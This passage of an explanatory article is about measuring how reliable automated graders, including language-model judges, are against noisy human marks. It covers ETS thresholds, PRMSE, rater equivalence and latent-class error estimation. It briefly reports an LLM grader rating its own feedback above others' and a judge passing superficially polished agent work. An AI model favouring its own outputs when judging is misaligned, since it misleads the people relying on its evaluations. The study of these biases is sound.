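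Using many second graders shows where the program falls in the range of qualified people, and makes the result depend less on one unusually careless or careful colleague. But the test is still relative. GPT-4.1 was better than the average physician at predicting what other physicians would say, but that is unlikely to reassure a patient, because its overall macro F1 (the average of its agreement on met and unmet criteria) was 0.71, and marks assigned at random in the right proportions would score about 0.5.

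### Why testing programmes also set a floor

Testing organisations faced these problems long before language models could grade essays. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, set out its requirements for automated essay scoring in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012).

| Requirement | Threshold | Reason |
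|---|---|---|
| Agreement between program and human | quadratic weighted kappa and correlation of at least 0.70 | the program should capture more signal than noise |
| Shortfall from human–human agreement | no more than 0.10 on either statistic | a program can reach 0.70 and still be much worse than a second person |
| Difference in average score | no more than 0.15 standard deviations | the program's scores should centre on the same point as human scores |
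| Difference in average score for any group of candidates | no more than 0.10 standard deviations | a small overall difference can hide a larger one for some candidates |

The floor of 0.70 is based on the share of variance that two sets of scores have in common, which is the square of their correlation. At a correlation of 0.70, that share is 49%, so the program accounts for about half of the variation in the human scores. This reasoning applies less exactly to weighted kappa, which equals the correlation only when the two sets of scores have the same average and spread.

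The floor is necessary because the relative test becomes easier as the human graders get worse. Two careless people will disagree often, so a mediocre program will match their level of agreement. In the study by Scarlatos and colleagues, the two people also ranked the tutoring examples, and their rank correlation was 0.06. A program that ranked the examples at random would have an expected correlation of zero, which is within 0.10 of the human figure, so an evaluator using only the relative test would have to accept it.

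The relative requirement is just as necessary. If two human graders agree with a weighted kappa of 0.95, a program at 0.75 meets the minimum but is far worse than the human grader it would replace.

Applying both thresholds to four of the studies gives different verdicts from the relative test alone.

| Study | Two humans | Program and human | At least 0.70? | Within 0.10 of the humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
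| *BLUEX v2* | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.64 | no | no |
| Hajizada and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.87 and 0.84 | yes | yes |
| Au and Noronha | 0.395 | 0.405 to 0.469 | no | yes |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | 0.948 | 0.886 | yes | yes |

The figures in the table are kappas, and those for the Linux exam are quadratic weighted. Gemini falls well short of parity but still passes both tests, because ETS allows a program to be somewhat worse than a second human. Only Au and Noronha's judge passes the relative test but fails the floor.

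These verdicts are rough because ETS designed its thresholds for essay scores spread over several levels. On a binary item that almost every essay passes, even careful graders would miss a threshold of 0.70, like the pair whose kappa fell to 0.23 in the skewed class. For such items it makes more sense to set separate thresholds for agreement on passes and on fails, using a sample that contains enough of each.

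A fair objection to a fixed floor is that it can reject a program as reliable as the marking it would replace. If a school already relies on single human marks that would have a kappa of 0.5 with a colleague's, rejecting a program with the same kappa protects no pupil and preserves an equally unreliable, more expensive system. Williamson and colleagues describe ETS approving programs just below the floor when people were barely above it, for example with a weighted kappa of 0.69 for the program and 0.71 for two humans.

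But this objection justifies the program only as a replacement for current practice, and low agreement between human graders is also a reason to question that practice. The school could clarify the rubric, train its graders or combine several people's marks. Replacing the human with an equally unreliable program would make poor marks cheaper to produce and could remove the pressure to improve them. With the floor in place, the evaluator has to ask whether any grader's marks on this task, human or machine, are good enough for the decision that depends on them.

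Modest agreement is enough for some decisions. In the study by Globerson and colleagues, the experts' agreement with each other was below the ETS floor, and the program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers then used only the program's scores to compare different ways of running the conversations. They report that the human scores gave qualitatively similar results, which is the right check for a comparison of group averages. This level of agreement would be a weak basis for telling one participant that they are poor at resolving conflict.

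### When the answers change

A program that passes every test on one set of answers may fail on the next, because its parity with a human grader applies only to the kinds of answers tested. Human graders can also misjudge unfamiliar work, but not necessarily the same work that the program misjudges.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated adverts, to a standard a client would accept. It set the judge's pass threshold so that the judge's overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and human evaluators passed 8.33%.

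The newer models' work looked better on the surface, and the judge could not always operate the professional software needed to inspect it. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a person could see at once by opening the file. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it was useful for tracking progress, but it was wrong about how much of the work a client would accept, which the benchmark is meant to measure.

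An automated grader's ratings can depend on an answer's source as well as its quality. Chen and colleagues compared the feedback that nine teaching assistants and a language model, OpenAI's o1, gave on beginners' programming answers. Three researchers and a language model then independently rated all the feedback. The language model rated its own feedback systematically higher than the researchers did. Testing such a grader only on feedback written by people would not have revealed this bias.

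An evaluator who replaces the second human with a program should still have two people grade a small random sample of new answers, and extra ones whenever a new model, question or group of candidates arrives. Two people are needed because the program's agreement with a human grader may fall only because the new answers are harder for everyone to grade.

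## Why a machine can agree with a human more than another human does

*BLUEX v2* called the agreement between its two reviewers a practical ceiling for its automated grader. Many researchers treat human–human agreement this way because they assume a program can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim in journal papers, university lectures and slides by textbook authors. They also cite an earlier survey that found 20 language-processing systems that scored higher than the agreement between human annotators.

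A program can agree with a human grader more often than a second human does, because disagreements between two people include the mistakes of both. If the program makes fewer mistakes than the second person, it will usually disagree with the first person less often.

### The rule for pass/fail items

Two people who are each right on 90% of binary items, with independent mistakes, agree on 82% of them. A grader that never made a mistake would agree with the first person on the 90% of items that person got right. A machine can therefore agree with a person more often than a second person does, so 82% is not a ceiling.

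More generally, if the first grader is right with probability *a* and another grader is right with probability *b*, then

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Write *m* for the machine's accuracy and *h* for the second grader's. Subtracting one agreement rate from the other gives

machine–human agreement − human–human agreement = (2*a* − 1)(*m* − *h*)

If the first grader is right more than half the time, the machine agrees with that grader more often than the second grader does if and only if the machine is more accurate than the second grader. The difference in agreement is smaller than the difference in accuracy. For example, a machine that is 5 points more accurate than the second grader will agree with the first grader 4 points more often if the first grader is right on 90% of items, and 2 points more often if the first grader is right on 70%.

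The formula also gives the true ceiling on agreement, which is the first grader's accuracy. If a machine agreed with a person on 95% of items and that person was right on 90%, the machine would have to share some of the person's mistakes.

The rule depends on three assumptions. Each item must have a right mark, which for an essay can only mean something like the mark most qualified graders would give. The first grader's mistakes must be independent of both the machine's and the second grader's. This is doubtful if the machine learned from human marks or if the same hard answers mislead everyone. The first grader must be as likely to make a mistake on answers that deserve to pass as on those that deserve to fail.

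This symmetry matters when the first grader is lenient. Suppose half of the essays deserve to pass, and the first grader passes all of those and 40% of the bad ones. The second grader passes every good essay and 30% of the bad ones, and so is right on 85% of essays. A machine is right on 90% of the good essays and 90% of the bad ones. Even if mistakes are independent within each kind of essay, the second grader agrees with the first on 77% of essays, while the more accurate machine agrees with the first on 74%.

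Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derived bounds on accuracy that don't require graders to be fully independent. They assume only that a human grader is at least as likely to be right when another is right as when the other is wrong. Two human graders' agreement rate is then at least the product of their accuracies. If they are equally accurate, their accuracy can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate, so two graders who agree 82% of the time are each at most 90.6% accurate.

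When the human reference is wrong, the machine is assumed to be at least as likely to give the right mark as any particular wrong one. Its accuracy is then at least as high as its agreement with the reference. For binary items, the assumption requires the machine to be right on at least half of the items that the reference gets wrong.

In the example, these bounds can't prove that a machine is more accurate than a person, even if the machine makes no errors. Its 90% agreement shows that it is right on at least 90% of items, but the people might be right on 90.6%. Comparing the machine with the majority vote of three such people would settle the question. The vote would be right on 97.2% of items, so the error-free machine would agree with it on 97.2%. This is above even the paper's more cautious bound on human accuracy, which is 93.8% for three graders. Xu and colleagues used pooled human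 labels in this way to conclude that some models were very probably more accurate than the average annotator at judging the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another. That conclusion depends on the two assumptions, which they could test directly only on toy tasks with known answers.

### How noisy marks can train a better grader

A program trained on people's marks can make fewer mistakes than those people if their mistakes are random, because these pull the program in different directions during training and largely cancel out.

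Richie and colleagues simulated this with two annotators who labelled items yes or no. Each label was partly random, but the probability of a yes rose with one measurable property of the item. A simple statistical model learned from 500 labels by each annotator, then gave each new item whichever label was more probable. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators had an average kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the model averaged about 0.35 with each of them.

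The model's advantage grew when the researchers made one annotator more willing than the other to say yes, because the model learned a threshold between the two. The program that Hajizada and colleagues tested may have had the same advantage, since its scores fell almost entirely between those of the two instructors. A score between the two will often be closer to the true score than either instructor's, unless one instructor was right.

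The model did worse than the annotators in 8 of the 54 combinations of settings tested. In all eight, the annotators also relied on a second property that the model had no access to, much as the instructors in the Linux exam could see a student's earlier answers and the models could not. Because the researchers chose the importance of this hidden property to make the model sometimes do worse, the other 46 combinations don't show how often real programs do better.

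### The same rule for scores

For items with many levels, and for total marks, classical test theory uses a simple model:

mark = true score + error

Each grader's errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores or to other graders' errors. Suppose one grader's marks have a variance of 100, of which 64 comes from real differences between answers and 36 from error, so their reliability is 0.64. Two such graders' marks have only the true scores in common, so their correlation is 64 ÷ 100 = 0.64.

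An error-free grader's marks have a variance of 64. The standard deviation is 8 for this grader's marks and 10 for the human's, so the correlation between them is 64 ÷ (8 × 10) = 0.80. In general, the correlation between two graders is the product of their correlations with the true score. A machine therefore correlates with the first grader more than the second grader does exactly when the machine's marks correlate better with the true scores than the second grader's do.

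Averaging two humans' marks halves the error variance to 18, which raises reliability to 64 ÷ 82 = 0.78. An error-free grader correlates with this average at √0.78 = 0.88, and a machine as noisy as one human correlates with it at 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.71.

| Grader | Correlation with one human | Correlation with the average of two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Another human, or a machine as noisy as one | 0.64 | 0.71 |
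| Error-free grader | 0.80 | 0.88 |

An evaluator who compares the machine's 0.71 with the two humans' 0.64 will conclude that the machine is better than a person, when it is exactly as good. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) warns against this comparison and recommends testing people and machines against the same reference marks. By the same arithmetic, the fair benchmark for the Linux exam was 0.965 rather than 0.949.

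With three graders, an evaluator can use the product rule to estimate each one's correlation with the true score. The square of the machine's correlation with the true score is the product of its correlations with the two humans, divided by the humans' correlation with each other. If we treat the kappas that Hajizada and colleagues reported as correlations, the program's correlation with the true score is √(0.87 × 0.84 ÷ 0.77) = 0.97, compared with 0.89 and 0.86 for the instructors. But both instructors had helped build the program, so its errors may well not have been independent of theirs.

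### How high agreement can go on real essays

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, turned this model into two reference values for quadratic weighted kappa. Both apply when the reference mark is the average or sum of two humans' marks, as in many essay-scoring benchmarks:

theoretical ceiling = √(reliability of the average)

human-like ceiling = √(reliability of one human × reliability of the average)

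The theoretical ceiling is the kappa of a program that predicts every true score perfectly. The human-like ceiling is the kappa of a program with as much error as one human, so a program with less error can exceed it. With a single-grader reliability of 0.64, the theoretical ceiling is 0.88 and the human-like ceiling is 0.71, as shown in the table.

Uto derived the ceilings as correlations and then converted them with an approximation:

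weighted kappa ≈ correlation × 2*s*₁*s*₂ ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (difference in averages)²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of marks. The factor after the correlation is 1 if the two sets have the same average and spread, and less than 1 otherwise. A program can adjust its marks to match a human's average and spread, but two humans may differ in severity, which lowers the kappa between them further. An evaluator can estimate both reliabilities from ordinary double-graded essays, using intraclass correlations.

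To test the ceilings, Uto simulated 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10 and added random errors to create two humans' marks. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, kappa between the humans averaged 0.68. The estimated theoretical ceiling was 0.90, and a grader who gave every essay its true score had an actual kappa of 0.89 with the average human mark. The estimate was slightly too high at all five error levels, by about 0.01 at most. Because the simulated errors were independent, the test shows that the formula works with rounded marks on a limited scale, but not that real graders meet its assumptions.

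Uto then applied the method to two public collections of essays. ASAP has eight sets of school essays, each with 723 to 1,805 essays marked by two people. ELLIPSE has essays by learners of English. Two of 26 trained graders marked each essay on six traits, such as grammar and cohesion. The table gives averages over the sets and traits.

| Quadratic weighted kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Between two humans | 0.75 | 0.50 |
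| Human-like ceiling | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Program based on BERT | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Stronger published program | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The programs are historical baselines. BERT is a small language model from 2018 that Uto trained on marked essays. The stronger programs date from 2022 for ASAP and 2024 for ELLIPSE. Their designers tested them on slightly different reference marks or samples, so the comparison with the ceilings is approximate.

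On ELLIPSE, the BERT program's kappa was higher than the kappa between two humans on five of the six traits, but below the human-like ceiling on all six. An evaluator who used human–human agreement as the standard would have wrongly concluded that the program graded most traits better than a person. The stronger program exceeded the human-like ceiling on every trait, so the averaged reference mark alone can't explain its lead over human–human agreement.

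The ceilings also show how strict the ETS floor of 0.70 can be. Dividing ELLIPSE's human-like ceiling by its theoretical ceiling gives 0.71, the kappa that an error-free program would have with one human. If an evaluator had only one human's marks for these essays, an error-free program would barely pass, and most very good programs would fail. Failure to reach 0.70 on such marks may therefore be due more to the human marks than to the program.

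Uto warns that the real ceiling may be lower if graders share a bias, because averaging their marks doesn't remove it. The reliability estimate counts whatever the two graders have in common as part of the true score.

### Proportional reduction in mean squared error

Researchers at ETS developed a statistic that estimates how well a program predicts the true scores rather than one person's marks. They call it the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

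PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between machine and true score ÷ variance of the true scores)

PRMSE is 1 for a program that predicts every true score perfectly and 0 for one that gives every answer the average mark. It falls below 0 if a program does worse than that.

Nobody can observe the true scores, but two humans' marks for the same answers show how large the human errors are. If the errors are independent, the average squared difference between two humans' marks is twice the error variance of one human. Suppose this average is 0.72, which makes the error variance 0.36. If one human's marks have a variance of 1, the true scores have a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If the average squared difference between the machine's marks and a human's is 0.45, the average squared difference between the machine's marks and the true scores is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. The proportional reduction in mean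 squared error (PRMSE) is therefore 1 − 0.09 ÷ 0.64 = 0.86.

Without the correction, the machine would seem to explain only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 of the variance in the human marks. This uncorrected figure is called R², and dividing it by the reliability of one human's marks gives PRMSE (0.55 ÷ 0.64). The correction makes it easier to compare programs tested on different people's marks, but it can't change the ranking of programs tested on the same marks.

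*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. It compared one program with pairs of humans whose marks correlated at 0.40 to 0.80. The program's R² against the average of the two humans ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the pair. Its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80.

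The simulation also exposed a weakness in the ETS requirement that a program's agreement with a human fall no more than 0.10 below human–human agreement. When the researchers tested programs against different pairs of humans and ranked them by this difference, some nearly perfect programs ranked below mediocre ones, because an error-free program's lead over a second human depends on how noisy the humans' scores are. At a human–human correlation of 0.65, nearly perfect programs had an average correlation of 0.80 with a human, a lead of 0.15, but at a human–human correlation of 0.95 their lead could be only about 0.02.

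Estimating PRMSE requires two human marks on only some of the answers, but those answers must be a random sample. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-graded answers, or perhaps 500 if the correlation between the two sets of human marks is above 0.65. With 100 answers and noisy graders, some of their PRMSE estimates reached 1.6, although the true value can't exceed 1. PRMSE also assumes that human errors are random, average zero and don't depend on the answer. Loukina and colleagues advise having many people each mark different answers, so that one person's severity doesn't affect the whole set, and checking that the two sets of human marks have a similar average and spread.

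*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from an English test in which pupils described a picture for up to 2 points. Two humans' marks correlated at 0.823. The program's estimated correlation with the true scores was 0.993, and its PRMSE was 0.986. These figures imply that the program's marks correlated at about 0.90 with one human's, well above the supposed ceiling of 0.823. The estimate of human error came from 568 pupils whose answers were graded by two humans. The program had learned from human marks, so any habit the graders shared would count in its favour.

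PRMSE favours marks with a narrow spread. In the example with a reliability of 0.64, a second human has a PRMSE of only 1 − 0.36 ÷ 0.64 = 0.44. Moving all of that person's marks 36% of the way towards the average would raise PRMSE to 0.64 without changing the ranking of the answers. This reduces the average error but also lowers the marks of the best answers, which is the compression OpRaise observed in language models.

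There is no agreed threshold for PRMSE, and similar values can have different consequences. Casabianca and colleagues altered the program's marks for the picture item and recalculated pupils' results on a shortened test. Stretching the marks lowered PRMSE to 0.68, but 98.7% of pupils stayed in the performance level they would have reached with human marks. Raising all the marks lowered PRMSE to 0.66, and only 92.2% of pupils stayed in the same level.

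Another item has a reported PRMSE of 0.25 and a reported quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86. These figures can't describe the same marks, because a positive PRMSE is never lower than R², and a kappa of 0.86 between marks with equal averages implies an R² of at least 0.43. One of the figures probably comes from a different sample or a different rounding of the marks.

Evaluators now also use PRMSE for language models. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, tested four models from 2025 on answers from Massachusetts school tests. GPT-5's kappa and PRMSE were both 0.95 in mathematics, but for written expression in English its kappa was 0.50 and its PRMSE 0.23. Tian and colleagues note that PRMSE requires more than one human score per answer, yet they describe only one official score for each. One score per answer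 isn't enough to separate human error from real differences between answers, so these values would be true PRMSEs only with an outside estimate of human error.

### How many humans a machine is worth

Resnick and colleagues measure a machine's performance by its rater equivalence, the smallest number of humans whose combined marks predict another human's mark as well as the machine does. Finding it requires several human marks per answer. The evaluator sets one person's mark aside as the reference, combines the marks of one, two, three or more of the others, and measures how well each combination predicts the reference. Repeating this with different people in each role gives a curve of performance against group size. The machine's rater equivalence is the group size at which the curve reaches the machine's performance on the same references.

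The true-score model shows what such a curve looks like. If each human has a reliability of 0.64, the average mark of a group has the following correlation with another human's mark:

| Humans in the group | Correlation with another human |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 |

A machine with a correlation of 0.73 performs as well as a group of about three people, and an error-free machine performs better than any finite group. Adding people to a group soon improves its performance very little, so a small error in measuring the machine's performance can change the equivalent group size from five people to ten.

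Resnick and colleagues applied the method to a program that detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, using labels from 10 to 20 people per comment. After they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack, the program was as informative as 7.63 people, though with a wide margin of error. Without the adjustment, the figure was 4.24. For a program that rated the credibility of news events, it was only 0.48, which means the program was as informative as asking one person about just under half of the events.

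The result depends on how the evaluator combines the human marks, because a poor method makes the group's predictions worse and the machine look better by comparison. In a third example, researchers measured how well Reddit votes predicted which of two images a person would prefer. When they combined the human answers using a statistical method that estimates how the next person will respond, the votes predicted as well as 2.39 people. When they used the raw share of people who chose each image, the votes appeared to predict as well as 11.41 people. The raw share from a single answer is always 0% or 100%, and the scoring rule heavily penalized this false certainty.

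Rater equivalence doesn't require a right answer or normally distributed errors, but it assumes that every human mark for an answer is an independent draw from the same pool of graders, which ignores lasting differences between individuals. It also measures how well a machine predicts people's marks, so a machine equivalent to seven people may still repeat a mistake that most people make. The equivalence figure may also stop applying once the machine is in use, for example if pupils learn to write for it.

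Ordinary double grading provides too few marks to use the method fully. With two marks per answer, one must be the reference, which leaves a group of one. The evaluator can tell whether the machine does better or worse than one human grader, but telling whether it matches a group of two or a group of five requires at least six human marks on each answer.

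## What one human's marks cannot show

Suppose a person marks 100 pass/fail items and gets 90 of them right, and a program agrees with the person on 90 items. Resnick and colleagues point out that the program could be perfect, disagreeing only on the 10 items the person got wrong. But it could also repeat all 10 of the person's mistakes and make 10 more of its own. It would then be right on only 80 items and still agree with the person on 90.

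Accuracies in between are also possible. If the program repeats *s* of the person's mistakes, it is right on 100 − 2*s* items. Each repeated mistake counts twice because the number of matches is fixed at 90, so for each one the program must also get wrong an item that the person got right.

Knowing that the person is 90% accurate doesn't help the evaluator in this example, who still doesn't know how often the person and the program are wrong together. Assuming that the two make mistakes independently would supply that figure, but Resnick and colleagues consider that assumption generally unsafe. Two graders have a shared error when they make the same mistake more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

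A second grader can reveal some shared errors. Suppose this grader is also right on 90% of items and makes mistakes independently of both the first grader and the program.

| | Perfect program | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Agreement with the first grader | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with the second grader | 90% | 74% |

The imitator's 74% comes from 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1. The two people agree on 82% of items, so the second grader's marks show that the imitator is worse than a person.

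Comparing the graders' marks can't reveal a mistake that all three make. Suppose whoever wrote the Market Street rubric meant "answers an objection" to require a reason, but both people and the program accept any reply. Of 100 essays, 10 dismiss an objection without giving a reason, and all three graders wrongly pass them. On the other 90, each grader is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each is then right on about 85.5% of all the essays, while each pair agrees on about 91%. An evaluator who assumed that all the mistakes were independent would calculate an accuracy of about 95.5%, which is 10 points too high. Adding more graders who read the item the same way would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

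### Programs tuned on one grader's marks

Developers often adjust a program to match one person's marks, either by training it on them or by rewriting its instructions wherever the two disagree. The person's random slips mostly cancel out, but the program can learn their habits, because these affect the marks in the same way every time.

Suppose the first grader gets 10 of 100 items wrong. Six of these mistakes come from a habit, such as failing any essay without a formal conclusion, and four are random slips. A program that learns the habit but makes no other mistakes will match this grader on 96 items, while an error-free program will match on only 90. Learning the habit therefore raises the program's agreement with the grader by 6 points while lowering its accuracy by 6 points.

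Testing the program on new answers won't reveal the problem if they are marked by the same person, who still has the habit. The evaluator needs marks from someone whose marks weren't used to tune the program. If a second grader is 90% accurate and doesn't share the habit, the tuned program will agree with that grader on only 85% of items. A fall from 96% to 85% is a clear warning. If the developers tuned the program on both people's marks, the evaluator will need a third person.

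*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays, raises a similar concern about performance estimates for programs trained on essays that only one rater had scored. In the study's main collection, each human rater typically decided half of an essay's score. In another collection with more raters, no one decided more than about a tenth, which made the scores more reliable and changed how well individual raters appeared to perform.

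People who see a program's marks can also adopt its mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), some people labeled quotations with suggestions from a language model and others labeled them without. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when measured against the labels of people who had worked without suggestions. Using labels from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions significantly inflated the models' measured performance. A second grader who has seen the program's marks therefore does not protect against shared error, and neither does a vote among many such graders.

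### Estimating accuracy from the marks alone

Statisticians have long tried to estimate graders' accuracy without an answer key. The first obstacle is that two graders provide too little data. On a binary item, they produce four counts, but these add up to a known total, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: the share of answers that deserve to pass, and each grader's error rates on good and bad answers. Many combinations of these five values usually fit the same counts. The counts from the skewed class of essays, for example, fitted both a careful pair of graders and a pair who caught fewer than half of the bad essays.

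*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives the general rule that with *R* graders there are 2*R* + 1 unknowns and 2ᴿ − 1 independent figures.

| Graders | Unknowns | Independent figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three graders are therefore enough if their errors are independent given the true mark. This means that when an answer deserves to fail, one grader wrongly passing it makes another no more or less likely to do the same, and likewise for wrongly failing an answer that deserves to pass. The graders' marks can still be strongly related across the whole set, but only because good answers tend to get passes from everyone.

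Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for estimating both the true marks and each grader's error rates. They developed it for errors in patient records. The method starts with a guess at the true marks, such as the majority vote. It treats these guesses as correct to estimate each grader's error rates, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer deserves to pass, giving more weight to more accurate graders. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

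The method also works for partial-credit items, but there are many more unknowns to estimate. With three graders and a four-level item, there are 39. In Dawid and Skene's own example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on four levels, which meant estimating 60 error rates. Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable unless the sample is very large.

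Walter and Irwig also worked through a binary example in which three readers separately checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed, if the majority is always right | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Cases missed, estimated by the model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarms, estimated by the model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

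The model's estimates of missed cases are higher because the majority can be wrong. By those estimates, about a quarter of the men whom only Reader 1 flagged had the condition. The estimates are imprecise despite the large sample, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men had the condition.

Reader 2 seems the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors by Readers 1 and 3. There are seven figures for seven unknowns, so none is left to test the assumption that the readers' errors are independent. A fourth reader would provide six spare figures, although Walter and Irwig caution that a test based on them may have little power.

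### Two graders and two groups of answers

Two graders can be enough to estimate both graders' error rates if they mark two groups of answers with different pass rates, as Hui and Walter (1980) showed for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. Each group provides three independent figures, six in total. If each grader has the same error rates in both groups, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and the share of good answers in each group.

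The careless pair of graders that fitted the skewed class failed only 45% of bad essays. They would pass 55% of a class even if every essay in it were bad, so they could not have failed half of the balanced class. Solving for both classes together gives two graders who are each right on about 95% of good essays and 95% of bad ones.

The equations have a second solution, in which both graders are wrong about 95% of the time and the true passes and fails are swapped. The evaluator can't rule this out from the marks, so they have to assume that the graders do better than chance.

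Hui and Walter's example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. They compared these estimates with results for 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% of those patients.

The comparison was valuable because the independence assumption was doubtful. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests looked for a reaction in the skin of the arm. If the two tests had often missed the same patients, the model would have counted many of those patients as healthy and underestimated how many cases the tests missed. The culture results showed no sign of this.

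It is hard to assume that an automated grader's error rates stay constant. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a language-model judge's error rates can depend on the work being graded, so evaluators generally can't apply rates measured on one AI agent to another. For example, the Center for AI Safety's judge for freelance projects matched people's overall pass rate on older models but passed newer models far too often. Human graders may also make more mistakes in a class with more borderline essays.

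### A calculation with two people and a program

The problem is simpler if each grader is equally likely to make a mistake on good and bad answers. The three rates at which pairs of graders agree are then enough to estimate all three accuracies. Let *e* stand for 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a grader who flips a coin and 1 for a perfect grader. If two graders make independent mistakes,

2 × agreement − 1 = *e*₁ × *e*₂

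In *BLUEX v2*, the two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgements, and the program agreed with the first reviewer on 89.5% and the second on 87.0%. The three products are 0.89, 0.79 and 0.74. For the first reviewer, *e* = √(0.89 × 0.79 ÷ 0.74) = 0.975, which means an accuracy of 98.7%. The same calculation gives 95.7% for the second reviewer and 90.5% for the program. These accuracies illustrate the method and are not results from the study.

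The accuracy estimates depend on very few judgements. If the second reviewer and the program had agreed on four fewer, the first reviewer's estimated accuracy would have been slightly over 100%.

The calculation also adds little to a simple count of how often each grader was outvoted. The agreement rates imply that all three graders gave the same mark on 171 judgements. The first reviewer was outvoted on 3, the second reviewer on 8 and the program on 18. If we assume the majority is always right, their accuracies are 98.5%, 96.0% and 91.0% respectively, almost the same as the formula's results.

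But suppose the two reviewers had misread some criteria in the same way and were wrong on 8 of the 18 judgements where the program disagreed with both of them.

| Accuracy | If the majority is always right | If both reviewers are wrong on 8 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Second reviewer | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Program | 91.0% | 95.0% |

The program is now the most accurate of the three, although none of the marks or agreement rates has changed. Eight such coincidences would be almost impossible if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, but a shared misreading could easily produce them. Errors that the program shared with one reviewer would instead make those two look better and the other reviewer look worse.

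All three could also be wrong on some of the 171 judgements where they agreed. The program that graded the answers had also written the criteria, using the exam boards' official answers. In one example, the official answer is that the molecule ATP provides the energy that separates two proteins, actin and myosin, during muscle contraction. The three criteria are that ATP provides energy, that the proteins' connections separate and that the answer names both proteins. An answer that never mentions separation can therefore get two-thirds of the marks. If an examiner would give it fewer, three graders who applied these criteria perfectly would all give it too many marks.

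If the program was lenient, as *BLUEX v2* reported, it also breaks the symmetry assumption. The formula still gives the right overall accuracy for all three graders if both reviewers' errors are symmetric and independent. It fails when two graders are biased in the same direction, because they then make the same mistakes more often than the formula allows for.

Language models often err in the same direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on pupils' Python programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of the 14 rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. For a panel like this, an evaluator would need separate error rates for valid and invalid answers, and even those would be misleading if the models accepted the same bad feedback.

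*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) instead makes no assumption about whether the judges' errors are correlated. It finds every set of error rates that is logically consistent with their marks. In *BLUEX v2*, the second reviewer and the program gave opposite marks on 26 judgements. One of them was wrong each time, so at least one made 13 or more mistakes and was at most 93.5% accurate. But we can't set a minimum accuracy for either from the marks alone, because both could be wrong when they agree.

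### How dependent errors distort the estimates

Two graders' mistakes can be dependent even if neither copies the other and their training differs, because some answers are harder for both to grade. Suppose each grader is right on 99% of easy answers and 80% of hard ones, and half of the answers are hard. If their mistakes are independent within each group, both graders will be wrong on 2.0% of all answers. If their mistakes were independent overall, that figure would be 1.1%. Medical tests have the same problem, because every test detects severe disease more easily than mild disease.

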